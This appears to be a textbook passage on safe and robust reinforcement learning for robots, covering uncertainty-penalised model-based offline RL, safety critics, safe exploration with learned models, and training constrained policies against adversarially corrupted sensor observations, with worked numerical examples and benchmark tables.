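A dynamics model fitted to the recordings lets the agent practise actions that nobody recorded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of the danger: the 2026 text points out that a policy trained for high predicted return can find and exploit the places where the model is wrong. MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation), which Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes such places less attractive by changing the reward:

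r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the weight of the uncertainty penalty. Often u is the disagreement within an ensemble of models, measured as the variance of their predictions. SPiDR later added such a penalty to the cost instead of applying it to the reward.

1. Train several dynamics models on the recordings.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the policy act in the learned model for a few steps. Such a simulated run is called a rollout.
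3. At each step, calculate u and subtract λ · u from the predicted reward.
4. Train the policy on the rollouts and the recordings with an ordinary algorithm, then return to step 2.

Suppose five models predict that a leap takes the robot 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 metres. Their mean is 1.0 and u is 0.068. For a slow step they predict 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 metres, so u is 0.00004. With λ = 100, the leap's predicted reward drops from 12 to 5.2, while the slow step's stays at almost 10. With λ below about 29, the policy would still leap.

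As with SPiDR, the guarantee depends on a penalty large enough to cover the model's errors. If the penalty is large enough, the return in the penalised model is a lower bound on the real return, but the developer cannot measure the errors for actions missing from the recordings. *UNIQ* (2026) adds that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, so a penalty weight that works for one robot may not suit another. It also describes a harsher variant called MOReL, which heavily penalises any move into a region where the models' predictions disagree.

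Both forms of pessimism do better on average than copying the recorded behaviour. Sims and colleagues list scores for twelve sets of recordings from three simulated robots, on a scale where 100 matches an expert. The averages are 36.5 for behaviour cloning, 61.6 for conservative Q-learning and 70.3 for MOPO. However, conservative Q-learning scored higher than MOPO on one mixture of recordings from the one-legged Hopper, with 96.9 against 81.6. All these scores measure return, not how often the robots fell.

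### Overestimating the chance of failure

A safety critic estimates the chance of future failure from a state and action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with the equation

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. With a discount of 0.99, an action that leads to certain failure three steps later gets a value of 0.97. If the agent then looks for actions with a low estimated risk, it tends to find those whose risk the critic underestimates. Selecting a minimum exploits errors just as selecting a maximum does.

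Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter this by reversing the sign of the first part of the conservative Q-learning objective. Their critic Q_C minimises

α · (E_data[Q_C(s, a)] − E_π[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q_C(s, a) − y)²]

where y is now the target for the chance of failure. The correction has the same size as before but raises the estimate. With α = 0.01, an action that the policy takes ten times as often as the data does gains nine percentage points of estimated risk.

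The agent uses the critic while it explores. It draws an action from the policy, rejects it if Q_C is above a threshold ε, and draws again. The threshold depends on recent experience:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − V̂)

Here χ is the permitted chance of failure per episode and V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 10% and a recent rate of 4%, ε is 0.0006. In the practical version, the agent draws 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so the threshold no longer affects the choice. The policy update also penalises estimated risk through a Lagrange multiplier, and a further limit keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

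Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in V̂, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk, δ limits the change in the policy, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. Overestimation lowers the bound, which is the formal argument for pessimism. The last term is often too large for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it equals 1,400 · ε_C, so a change of 0.001 in one state adds 1.4 to a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

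In five simulated domains covering navigation, manipulation and locomotion, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. Some failures are unavoidable when such an agent starts without data, because it learns what a failure is only from a signal it receives when it fails.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic can become too pessimistic because its training data often includes the random behaviour of early policies. If a robot stood safely a metre from an edge and then wandered over it at random, the critic learns that standing there is dangerous. They therefore train the critic on episodes in which it already blocks risky actions, so that sensible behaviour follows a safe position. They do this first in an environment where failures do little harm.

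### Caution around unfamiliar pedestrians

An agent can also use uncertainty directly when choosing an action. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* for a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving pedestrian. Neural networks predict the chance of a collision for each of 11 headings, and two techniques estimate how reliable each prediction is.

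The first is bootstrapping. Each of five networks starts from different random parameters and trains on its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement. The second is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, but here it stays on in use, so the same network gives a different answer each time. Twenty passes through each of the five networks give 100 predictions, in an average of 32 milliseconds. The vehicle takes the heading with the lowest value of

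200 · variance + 25 · mean + 2 · time to goal

where the mean and variance are those of the 100 predicted collision chances. Suppose two headings take equally long. One has a mean collision chance of 10% and a variance of 0.04, and the other has a mean of 20% and a variance of 0.001. Leaving out the time, their costs are 10.5 and 5.2, so the vehicle takes the heading with the higher but more certain estimate. Early in training the weight on the variance is negative, which sends the vehicle towards unfamiliar situations to gather data.

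Lütjens and colleagues trained the networks with pedestrians who cooperate to avoid collisions, then corrupted the vehicle's observations. The table gives the total variance over all headings.

| Test condition | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Noise added to position and speed | 0.82 |
| Pedestrian's speed hidden | 1.37 |
| A fifth of observations missing | 1.93 |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 |

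The cautious vehicle had fewer collisions than a version without the variance term in three of the four unfamiliar conditions, and a similar number with missing observations. However, the uncertainty did not rise significantly when pedestrians stopped cooperating, which was the situation that had motivated the work. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that uncooperative pedestrians may resemble the training data, since cooperative ones also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout underestimates uncertainty. Under either explanation, the variance term gives no extra protection against a person who behaves unexpectedly but produces ordinary-looking observations.

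### Does disagreement track the real error?

An uncertainty estimate can fail to rank predictions from more to less reliable, or it can rank them correctly but be too large or too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested for both errors in a published ensemble of five models that predicts the movement of a four-legged robot and uses the models' disagreement as a reward penalty.

Disagreement ranked the errors well but greatly understated their size. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, its rank correlation with the real error was 0.90. If disagreement were a correct standard deviation, 68% of the errors would lie within it, but only 16% did after one step and 4.6% after 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps.

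Singh traced part of the shortfall to the design. The five models share about 89% of their parameters, so only the remaining parameters can make their predictions differ. The software also feeds all five models the same average prediction at every step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When each model continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%.

If disagreement understates error by a constant factor, a developer can compensate by raising λ, the weight on the reward penalty. No single factor can correct estimates of drift in long rollouts, because the required factor grows with the length of the rollout. Singh measured one robot walking on flat ground and trained no policy, so the effect on safety is unknown. Anyone with a similar model can repeat the check by holding out whole episodes and comparing disagreement with error separately for each number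 of steps ahead.

Disagreement may also fail to give a good ranking away from the training data, as happened in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. In that paper, combining disagreement with a separate score for closeness to the training data improved the overall ranking.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from camera images by compressing them into a short internal description and predicting how it changes. On four simulated tasks, they started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon dropped to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards situations common in the training data, regardless of what the robot would really have done. The models also predicted too much reward, possibly because the robot was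 doing well in those situations. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore shrink during such a rollout while the predictions became less reliable.

Berger and colleagues contrast this with models of directly measured quantities such as joint angles, whose predictions became unstable and visibly uncertain from unfamiliar states. For such models, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, argue that disagreement between models is a good proxy for error, provided the models have enough capacity. Without enough capacity, all the models can make the same mistake, like the simulators that left out loose tiles. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this error "model inadequacy", and more data does not remove it.

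### Why penalties may work for another reason

MOPO's success suggests that disagreement identifies the model's errors well enough to be useful. Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. This removed all model error, so every penalty for it was zero. The policies did not improve, which suggests that model error was not the only problem.

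The table gives some of their scores for MOBILE, a recent method with such a penalty, and for their own method, RAVL. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" recordings add data from an expert.

| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
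| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

On five of the nine datasets tested, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% when it used the true dynamics instead of a learned model. Other methods that penalise model error would also score lower, since they all follow the same procedure without the penalty.

Sims and colleagues blame the short rollouts. Suppose the recordings cover positions up to 10 metres, the robot moves at most a metre per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. The robot can then reach 15 metres only on the last step of a rollout. The algorithm uses the value at 15 metres to update the value at 14 metres, but no rollout continues from 15 metres, so it never updates the value there. If the network's initial value at 15 metres is 50, the updates set the values of the positions before it to 49.5, 49.0 and so on, and the policy learns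 to head for 15 metres. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

In a small test problem with the true dynamics, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states in training, restored good performance. On the standard benchmark, the estimated values grew so large that it would have taken rewards of around 100 million to produce them, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Errors in the predicted rewards therefore cannot have caused the growth.

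Penalties for model uncertainty still help because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where the models also disagree more. RAVL addresses the values directly. It trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update:

y = r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Critics tend to differ most where none of them has had any training, so the minimum is lowest at the edge-of-reach states.

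The result does not show that model error is harmless. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and that harder tasks could have both problems and need both remedies. But the result does make benchmark scores weaker evidence that disagreement tracks error. It also means that improving the model could make a policy worse, because the penalty that had been masking the other problem shrinks. One simple check is to compare the critic's estimates with the largest possible return. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount is 0.99, any estimate above 100 must be wrong.

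### Exploring safely with a learned model

A robot that collects new data as it learns has to visit unfamiliar states without failing in them.

Frauenknecht and colleagues handle this by limiting where the model is used. They end a rollout when the uncertainty of a single step exceeds one threshold, or when the uncertainty added up over the rollout exceeds another. The region in which the model is certain grows as the robot collects data. With this approach, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without active control, learned to race from 11 minutes of real data and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. That result concerns speed of learning, and the same group tested safety separately.

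In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) treat leaving the region where the model is certain as a failure. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps.

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on all the real data so far.
2. Inside the model, train a safety filter, which replaces risky actions at run time, to avoid both failures and uncertain states.
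3. Train the control policy with the filter in place, and let the robot collect real data.
4. Add the new data and start again with a larger certain region and a less restrictive filter.

Dyna-SAuR was tested in simulation on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal and on a two-legged walking robot, with ten random seeds for each. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of three other methods, and on the cart task it failed at most once per seed. One of the other methods, which used the same kind of model without any safety mechanism, earned higher returns on both tasks.

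The failure count excludes the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs before it can start. On the walking robot, performance was good but stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the region where the model is certain expands slowly when the state has many components (17 for this robot). The method has no strict safety guarantee and is safe only to the extent that the model is accurate where the ensemble agrees. The findings of Berger and colleagues suggest that relying on this agreement would be risky for models that learn from images.

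*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy to stay within its cost budget in every model in a sampled set. Checking only the average model is not enough, because if one model predicts that a car will drift left into a pile of tyres and another that it will drift right into a wall, their average predicts that it will pass safely between the two. In two simulated tasks, a policy that met the budget only in the average model exceeded it when run in the task itself, while the paper's method, SBSRL, stayed within it throughout training.

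For exploration, SBSRL requires each new policy to encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted return already does so, the requirement has no effect. Otherwise, the agent chooses a more informative policy from those that meet the budget in every model.

The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to lie within a distance ζ of reality. The number of models M that ensures this, except with probability δ, satisfies

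M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d · (B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where d is the number of components in the state, B limits how far reality may differ from the starting model, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. For d = 2, B = 1, φ = 1 and δ = 5%, 59 models are enough. For d = 4, B = 2 and φ = 3, the formula requires about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models worked in practice, but with fewer models the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the developer starts with at least one policy that is safe in all plausible models.

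SBSRL also ran on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal. Its neural network ensemble was first trained on recorded drives. Over three seeds, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that checked only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit applied to its expected total per episode, so it would still permit a rare hard crash.

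## Training against corrupted observations

Most of the methods described so far prepare a policy for dynamics that differ from the simulator's, but assume that the policy receives correct observations of its state. A robot with a perfect model of its own body can still walk off a platform if its sensor overestimates the distance to the edge by ten centimetres. Training can also prepare a policy for such errors, once the developer has decided which ones to expect.

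### A false observation of an unchanged world

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the model that most later work uses, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP: for each state s, a set B(s) of false observations that may replace it. Usually B(s) contains every observation whose normalised readings each differ from the true ones by at most ε. An adversary ν picks an observation ν(s) from the set, the policy draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), and the world moves on from the true state s. The aim is the highest return under the most harmful choice of observations:

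maximise over π of { min over ν of J(π∘ν) }

where π∘ν is the policy acting on what the adversary shows it.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of { Σ π(a | ŝ) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] }

where the outer sum covers all actions and the inner one all next states. In the robust Bellman update for unknown dynamics, the minimum covers the places where the world might go. Here it covers what the policy might see.

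The adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP, in which its action is a false observation and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the most harmful sensor errors.

Finding the best policy is harder, and Zhang and colleagues prove that one may not exist. Their example has three states in a ring. At each step the agent stays or moves to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any of the three states to the agent.

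| Policy | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Value in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, true observations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, false observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore their observations, so the adversary can't reduce their reward. An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as each of them in every state. To earn 100 in states 2 and 3, it must stay even when it observes state 1, because the adversary can report state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing, while tossing a coin would earn 50. So no policy is best in every state, as one always is in an ordinary MDP, and a developer has to decide which starting states matter most.

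The proof covers stationary policies, which use only the current observation. A policy that remembers earlier observations may do better.

### Penalising actions that change too easily

The loss from false observations is small if they barely change the policy's action probabilities, as the bound by Ying and colleagues also shows. SA-PPO, the 2020 paper's version of PPO, therefore penalises the change directly. For an action drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, the penalty in state s is

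½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of ((μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ)²

Suppose the standard deviation of a robot's push is 2 newtons. The penalty is 2 if the worst permitted sensor error moves the mean push from 10 to 14 newtons, but 0.125 if it moves the mean only to 11 newtons.

1. Run the policy on true observations and record the states it visits.
2. For each recorded state, search B(s) for the false observation that moves the mean action furthest.
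3. Add the penalties, multiplied by a weight κ, to the usual PPO loss and update the policy.

The search can follow the gradient from a random point near the true state, because the gradient is zero at the true state itself. Alternatively, convex relaxation calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output can move within B(s). This takes longer, but it can also certify that no permitted error changes the action in a given state by more than a known amount.

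For agents that choose among a few discrete actions, the penalty keeps the preferred action rated above the others. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered a standard agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

Random noise is a poor test for this weakness. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, PPO earned an average return of 4,620 with true observations and 4,480 with random errors. The worst of the five attacks in the 2020 paper reduced the return to 914 with errors within the same limit. A policy trained with the penalty earned 4,912 with true observations and 2,468 under the worst attack.

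### Training beside a learned adversary

A policy can be vulnerable even if its network is not oversensitive. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed this on a small grid with traps. The agent stored its policy in an exact table instead of a neural network, but an adversary that could report a neighbouring square as the agent's position still repeatedly drove it into a trap. A planner that used the history of observations found a policy that almost eliminated the adversary's effect.

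Memory helps because the problem is a POMDP once the adversary is fixed. For example, a robot that measured 50 centimetres to an edge and then moved 10 centimetres towards it has reason to doubt a new reading of 60. The planner works only on small problems, so the 2021 paper trains an LSTM, a neural network with memory, against a learned adversary. This method, called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps.

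1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the policy on its false observations and update the policy with PPO.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the adversary, a second network that sees the true state and proposes a shift for each reading. Cut any shift that exceeds ε down to ε, and reward the adversary with the negative of the robot's reward.

Training against corrupted observations resembles RARL, but the adversary changes the agent's sensor readings instead of applying forces. Earlier attempts used the critic's gradient to generate false observations, and training on them often ruined the policy. In the 2020 tests on the one-legged Hopper, a policy trained with such errors at half the steps earned a reward of 174 when its observations were left undisturbed, compared with 3,168 for plain PPO.

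The next table shows the undisturbed return and, after the arrow, the lowest average return under six types of attack, including the learned adversary. For each method and robot, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
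| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The negative returns come from robots that the adversary made run backwards. Memory alone gave little protection, and PPO with an LSTM fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Training against the adversary with both memory and the penalty was the most robust method on all four robots, which fits the view that the penalty and the adversary correct different weaknesses.

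### What robustness costs when the sensors are accurate

Sensors are accurate most of the time, so developers also need to know how robust training affects performance without disturbances. In the 2021 results, SA-PPO's undisturbed return was 17% higher than PPO's on Hopper, but 25% lower on Ant and 49% lower on HalfCheetah. The combined method's return was at most 14% lower than PPO's. On Hopper, the largest penalty weight tested reduced the undisturbed return to 1,436, and no weight gave as much robustness as ATLA's adversarial training.

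The loss of undisturbed return from adversarial training varies widely between implementations. ATLA without memory lost 14% to 30% of PPO's undisturbed return. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained against the strongest adversary they could find, on the same four robots and with the same limits on the errors. Their policies lost 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, but the worst-case return on Ant rose from −3,107 to 1,648.

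Li and colleagues argue that much of this loss comes from the training process. They study the case where sensor errors are too small to change which action is best. The best ordinary policy is then also the best policy under attack, so a perfect learning algorithm would lose nothing. This is consistent with the three-state ring result, because there the false reports do change the best action. But against the strongest adversary, gradient-based training can get stuck at many mediocre policies, because every small change to them lowers the worst-case return.

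Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training so that the policy can keep improving. It consistently beat plain adversarial training in their tests. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy gains little robustness if the adversary stays weak throughout training.

Better training cannot recover all the reward lost by making a policy robust to observation errors. At the edge of a platform, an error of a few centimetres changes the best action from stepping to stopping. A robot that must be safe under such errors has to stay further from the edge, and the detour reduces its reward however well the algorithm learns.

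### Why a cost budget leaves no room for error

The results so far measure return, but a controller with a safety limit also has to keep its cost within that limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved that whenever breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best policy that obeys it has an average cost exactly equal to the limit. They call such problems "tempting".

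The robot with a fast and a slow route was one example, since its best policy took the fast route just often enough to use up the budget. The general proof uses the same kind of mixing and assumes that the controller may randomise once per episode. If a policy left part of the budget unused, the controller could increase its reward and still meet the limit by following a riskier, more rewarding policy in a small share of episodes.

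Any sensor error that raises the average cost of an optimal policy, however slightly, therefore pushes it over the limit. An error that raises its reward must do the same, because a policy acting on false observations still behaves like some policy of the true state, and no such policy can earn more reward than the optimal one while staying within the limit.

A developer who monitors only for falling performance will miss a sensor error that makes the robot faster and less safe. Reward is often easy to measure while the robot runs, but a loss of safety may not show up until the robot collides with something.

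### Testing constrained policies with false readings

Liu and colleagues tested trained policies on two tasks with three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged ant). In the run task, the robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit or crosses the boundary on either side. In the circle task, it earns reward for running around a large circle but has to stay in a region smaller than the circle's radius. The base algorithm was PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. They trained five policies per method from different random seeds and ran each for 50 episodes under each disturbance. The disturbances could shift each normalised reading by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and ant.

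They introduced two adversaries. The cost-raising one solves

ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of E[Q_c(s, a)], with a drawn from π(· | ŝ)

where Q_c is a learned estimate of future cost. It looks for the false observation that leads to the most costly action in the true state. The reward-raising adversary does the same with the estimate of future reward. Both follow gradients through the policy and the critic, and need less than 10 milliseconds for each observation.

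On the car's run task, standard training gave an average reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. Under the reward-raising adversary, the reward rose to 625 and the cost to 184. The cost-raising adversary had almost the same effect.

An older attack, which maximizes the change in the policy's action, was much less revealing. Even when Liu and colleagues restricted it to high-risk states, it raised the car's cost only to 3.7. Without that restriction, it raised the cost on the circle task less than random noise did. A car that drives badly earns less reward, but it may also stay away from places where it could break the rules.

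The theorem about unspent budgets does not fully explain these results, since the trained policies had almost no cost before the disturbance. The cost probably jumped because a car just below the speed limit has a cost of zero, while one just above it incurs a cost at every step. The disturbed cost of 184 varied by less than one between episodes, which suggests that the car was speeding for nearly the whole run. A small average cost therefore did not mean that the policy kept a margin below the speed limit.

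### Training the policy to keep a margin

Liu and colleagues then used both adversaries in training:

1. Run the policy on false observations from the adversary, and record the true rewards and costs.
2. Update the policy and the multiplier as usual, so that the policy has to meet the budget while it is being misled.
3. Update the reward and cost estimates that the adversary uses.
4. Raise the limit on the errors a little, up to its final value, and repeat.

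The limit starts low, as with the forces in RARL, so that the policy can still explore. The table compares the resulting car policies with three alternatives. "Disturbed" results are those under the reward-raising adversary.

| Task | Training | Undisturbed reward | Undisturbed cost | Disturbed reward | Disturbed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Standard | 561 | 0.16 | 625 | 184 |
| Run | Random noise | 557 | 0 | 583 | 184 |
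| Run | Smoothness penalty | 534 | 0 | 567 | 12 |
| Run | Cost-raising adversary | 506 | 0 | 549 | 0.02 |
| Run | Reward-raising adversary | 498 | 0 | 552 | 0.04 |
| Circle | Standard | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 |
| Circle | Random noise | 430 | 0.06 | 313 | 95 |
| Circle | Smoothness penalty | 436 | 0.34 | 469 | 94 |
| Circle | Cost-raising adversary | 270 | 0 | 248 | 9.0 |
| Circle | Reward-raising adversary | 275 | 0 | 281 | 1.7 |

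The rewards on the run task suggest that adversarial training taught the cars to drive slowly enough that even the worst sensor error would not take them over the speed limit. The two adversarially trained cars earned about 500 with accurate sensors and about 550 when misled, both below the 561 that the standard car earned at its normal speed. Training with random noise did not teach the cars to leave this margin below the limit.

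This margin reduces reward much more on some tasks than on others. Training with the cost-raising adversary lowered the reward earned without disturbances by 10% to 24% on the run tasks and by 35% to 56% on the circle tasks. On the car's circle task, that reward fell from 447 to 270. On the run tasks, driving slightly below the speed limit loses little reward, but on the circle tasks the margin probably keeps the robot further from the circle it is rewarded for following.

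The protection was also less complete for the other robots. The drone trained against the cost-raising adversary still had a cost of 13.5 on the run task when the reward-raising adversary corrupted its observations, down from 79 with standard training.

Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that meets its budget under the adversary that maximises cost also meets it under every other error of the permitted size. The drone's cost was only 3.0 under the cost-raising adversary it had trained against, but it was still unsafe under other errors, so that adversary cannot have been the worst one. In practice, the adversary relies on learned estimates of future cost, which assume that the policy will observe the true state from the next step onwards. A developer should therefore test with adversaries that were not used in training.

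The reward-raising adversary has the same limitation. It lowered the standard policy's reward from 447 to 296 on the car's circle task, so a monitor tracking reward would have detected this disturbance.

### Why smooth policies can still be unsafe

The smoothness penalty protected reward well but safety poorly. On the circle task, the penalised car's reward rose from 436 to 469 under the reward-raising adversary, while its cost rose from 0.34 to 94. The penalty made this violation harder to notice than it was with standard training. On the run task, the penalty did not reduce the ant's cost under disturbance (123, compared with 121 for standard training). The penalty helped most on the car's run task, but a cost of about 12 remained.

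The penalty restricts how much an error can change the action, but it does not require a margin below the safety limit. If a car drives at 99% of the speed limit, an error that adds 2% to its speed puts it over the limit. The penalty is also the same for all changes of equal size, whether they make the car brake too hard or too late.

When Liu and colleagues applied the penalty to the false observations that most increase cost or reward, instead of those that most change the action, several policies failed to learn the task. On the ant's circle task, the reward was below 1, compared with 187 for standard training. They explain that these false observations often resemble states where the robot is doing well. The penalty then forces the policy to act in good states as it would in worse ones, which stops it from learning the behaviour that earns reward.

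A smaller cost budget would not have added much margin either, because the standard car's cost was already close to zero. Training with a speed limit below the real one addresses the problem more directly, but the developer has to know how much speed a sensor error can add.

In later work, adversarial training does not always outperform the smoothness penalty. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) built its attacks from demonstrations, without access to the controller's internals. Against these attacks, the penalty reduced the cost, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. This may be because training against an adversary mainly prepares the policy for the kinds of errors that adversary produces.

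Real sensor errors also tend to persist, as when a camera stays misaligned for a whole run. *TCRL* (2026) trains constrained policies against errors that depend on one another over time. It estimates the worst-case cost directly with a network, so it does not need to build an adversary.

### Which penalties survive stronger tests

A defence can look strong because it was tested only against weak attacks. The learned adversary of 2021 lowered the worst-case return of SA-PPO on Ant from 3,412 to 2,511. Andam and colleagues later tested each policy against 2,328 learned adversaries with different settings, which took about 1,382 processor-hours per policy.

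Policies trained with some well-known penalties lost most or all of their return under attack. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone gave a return of 6,129 undisturbed and 401 under the worst type of attack. WocaR-RL, a method that favours actions with a good estimated worst case, fell from 5,666 to −89 on HalfCheetah. The 2021 tests had found a worst case of 2,908 for a Walker2d policy trained with the smoothness penalty, but that policy also earned less undisturbed, so the stronger tests may not account for the whole difference between 2,908 and 401.

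Combining the smoothness penalty with existing methods gave more robust results. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL with the penalty scored 4,786 without attack and at least 4,397 under attack. Andam and colleagues explain this with new bounds on the loss under attack. Each bound contains the term that an existing method minimises, plus a smoothness term that the method leaves out.

They also replaced the fixed penalty weight with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts automatically, like the one on the cost constraint in a constrained MDP. The policy maximises its return while keeping an estimated upper bound on the loss under attack to at most a fraction η of that return. On Walker2d, training with the smoothness penalty and this self-adjusting weight gave a return of 5,763 without attack and at least 3,866 under attack.

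A stricter tolerance did not always make the policy more robust. For one version on HalfCheetah, tightening η from 20% to 10% reduced the return under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888. Every method remained vulnerable on Hopper, where the best worst-case return was 1,487. Returns also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of up to about 2,000 for the more robust policies on Walker2d.

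These figures come from the best policies found in a search over settings, so a developer who trains only one policy may do worse. They also measure only return, and given how the penalised car behaved on the circle task, a high worst-case return is no evidence that a policy stays within a cost limit.

Some defences do more damage than the errors they are meant to stop. The benchmark *RoAd-RL* (2026) tested two defences that track earlier observations, OutlierClip and AdversarialDetector. In a highway driving simulation, a policy trained with the SAC algorithm was largely robust without any defence, and both defences substantially reduced its performance by distorting what it observed. Defences based on smoothing helped in a lunar landing task, where the undefended policies were vulnerable. Developers should test every defence on undisturbed episodes before relying on it.

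### When the error changes what the image means

For a policy that acts on camera images, a limit on the change to each pixel poorly represents what can go wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that changes within such a limit rarely alter the meaning of an image. In their driving example, noise of up to 15/255 per pixel is plainly visible but does not remove or move the pedestrians. Some recent defences handle this kind of disturbance well by using a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to recover the true scene.

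Sun and colleagues built an attack called SHIFT that produces clean, realistic images showing a different situation from the real one. They trained a diffusion model on episodes without attacks to generate a plausible next image from the recent ones. During the attack, they steer the model towards images that lead the policy to a bad action in the true state, while a second network keeps the images realistic. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing, and another shows the car a consistent but imaginary drive in which it has already passed the crossing.

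The SHIFT attack broke all the defences tested and cut the agents' total reward by more than half in various environments. Its false images contain no noise for a defence to remove, and they agree with one another, so comparing an image with earlier ones does not expose it. The attacker in these tests knew the true state, the policy and the defences, which few real attackers would.

Sensors can also make errors of this kind without an attacker. The terrain mapper that reported solid floor under a robot on a high platform misinterpreted the scene, and training on readings that are off by a few centimetres would not have prepared a policy for that error. A developer can widen the uncertainty set by hiding objects from the simulated camera for part of an episode, or by replaying mistakes recorded from the real perception system. A policy with memory can then learn to keep braking for a pedestrian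 who has vanished from the image, although it cannot learn to brake for one the sensors never detected.

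## Adding a runtime filter that can override the policy

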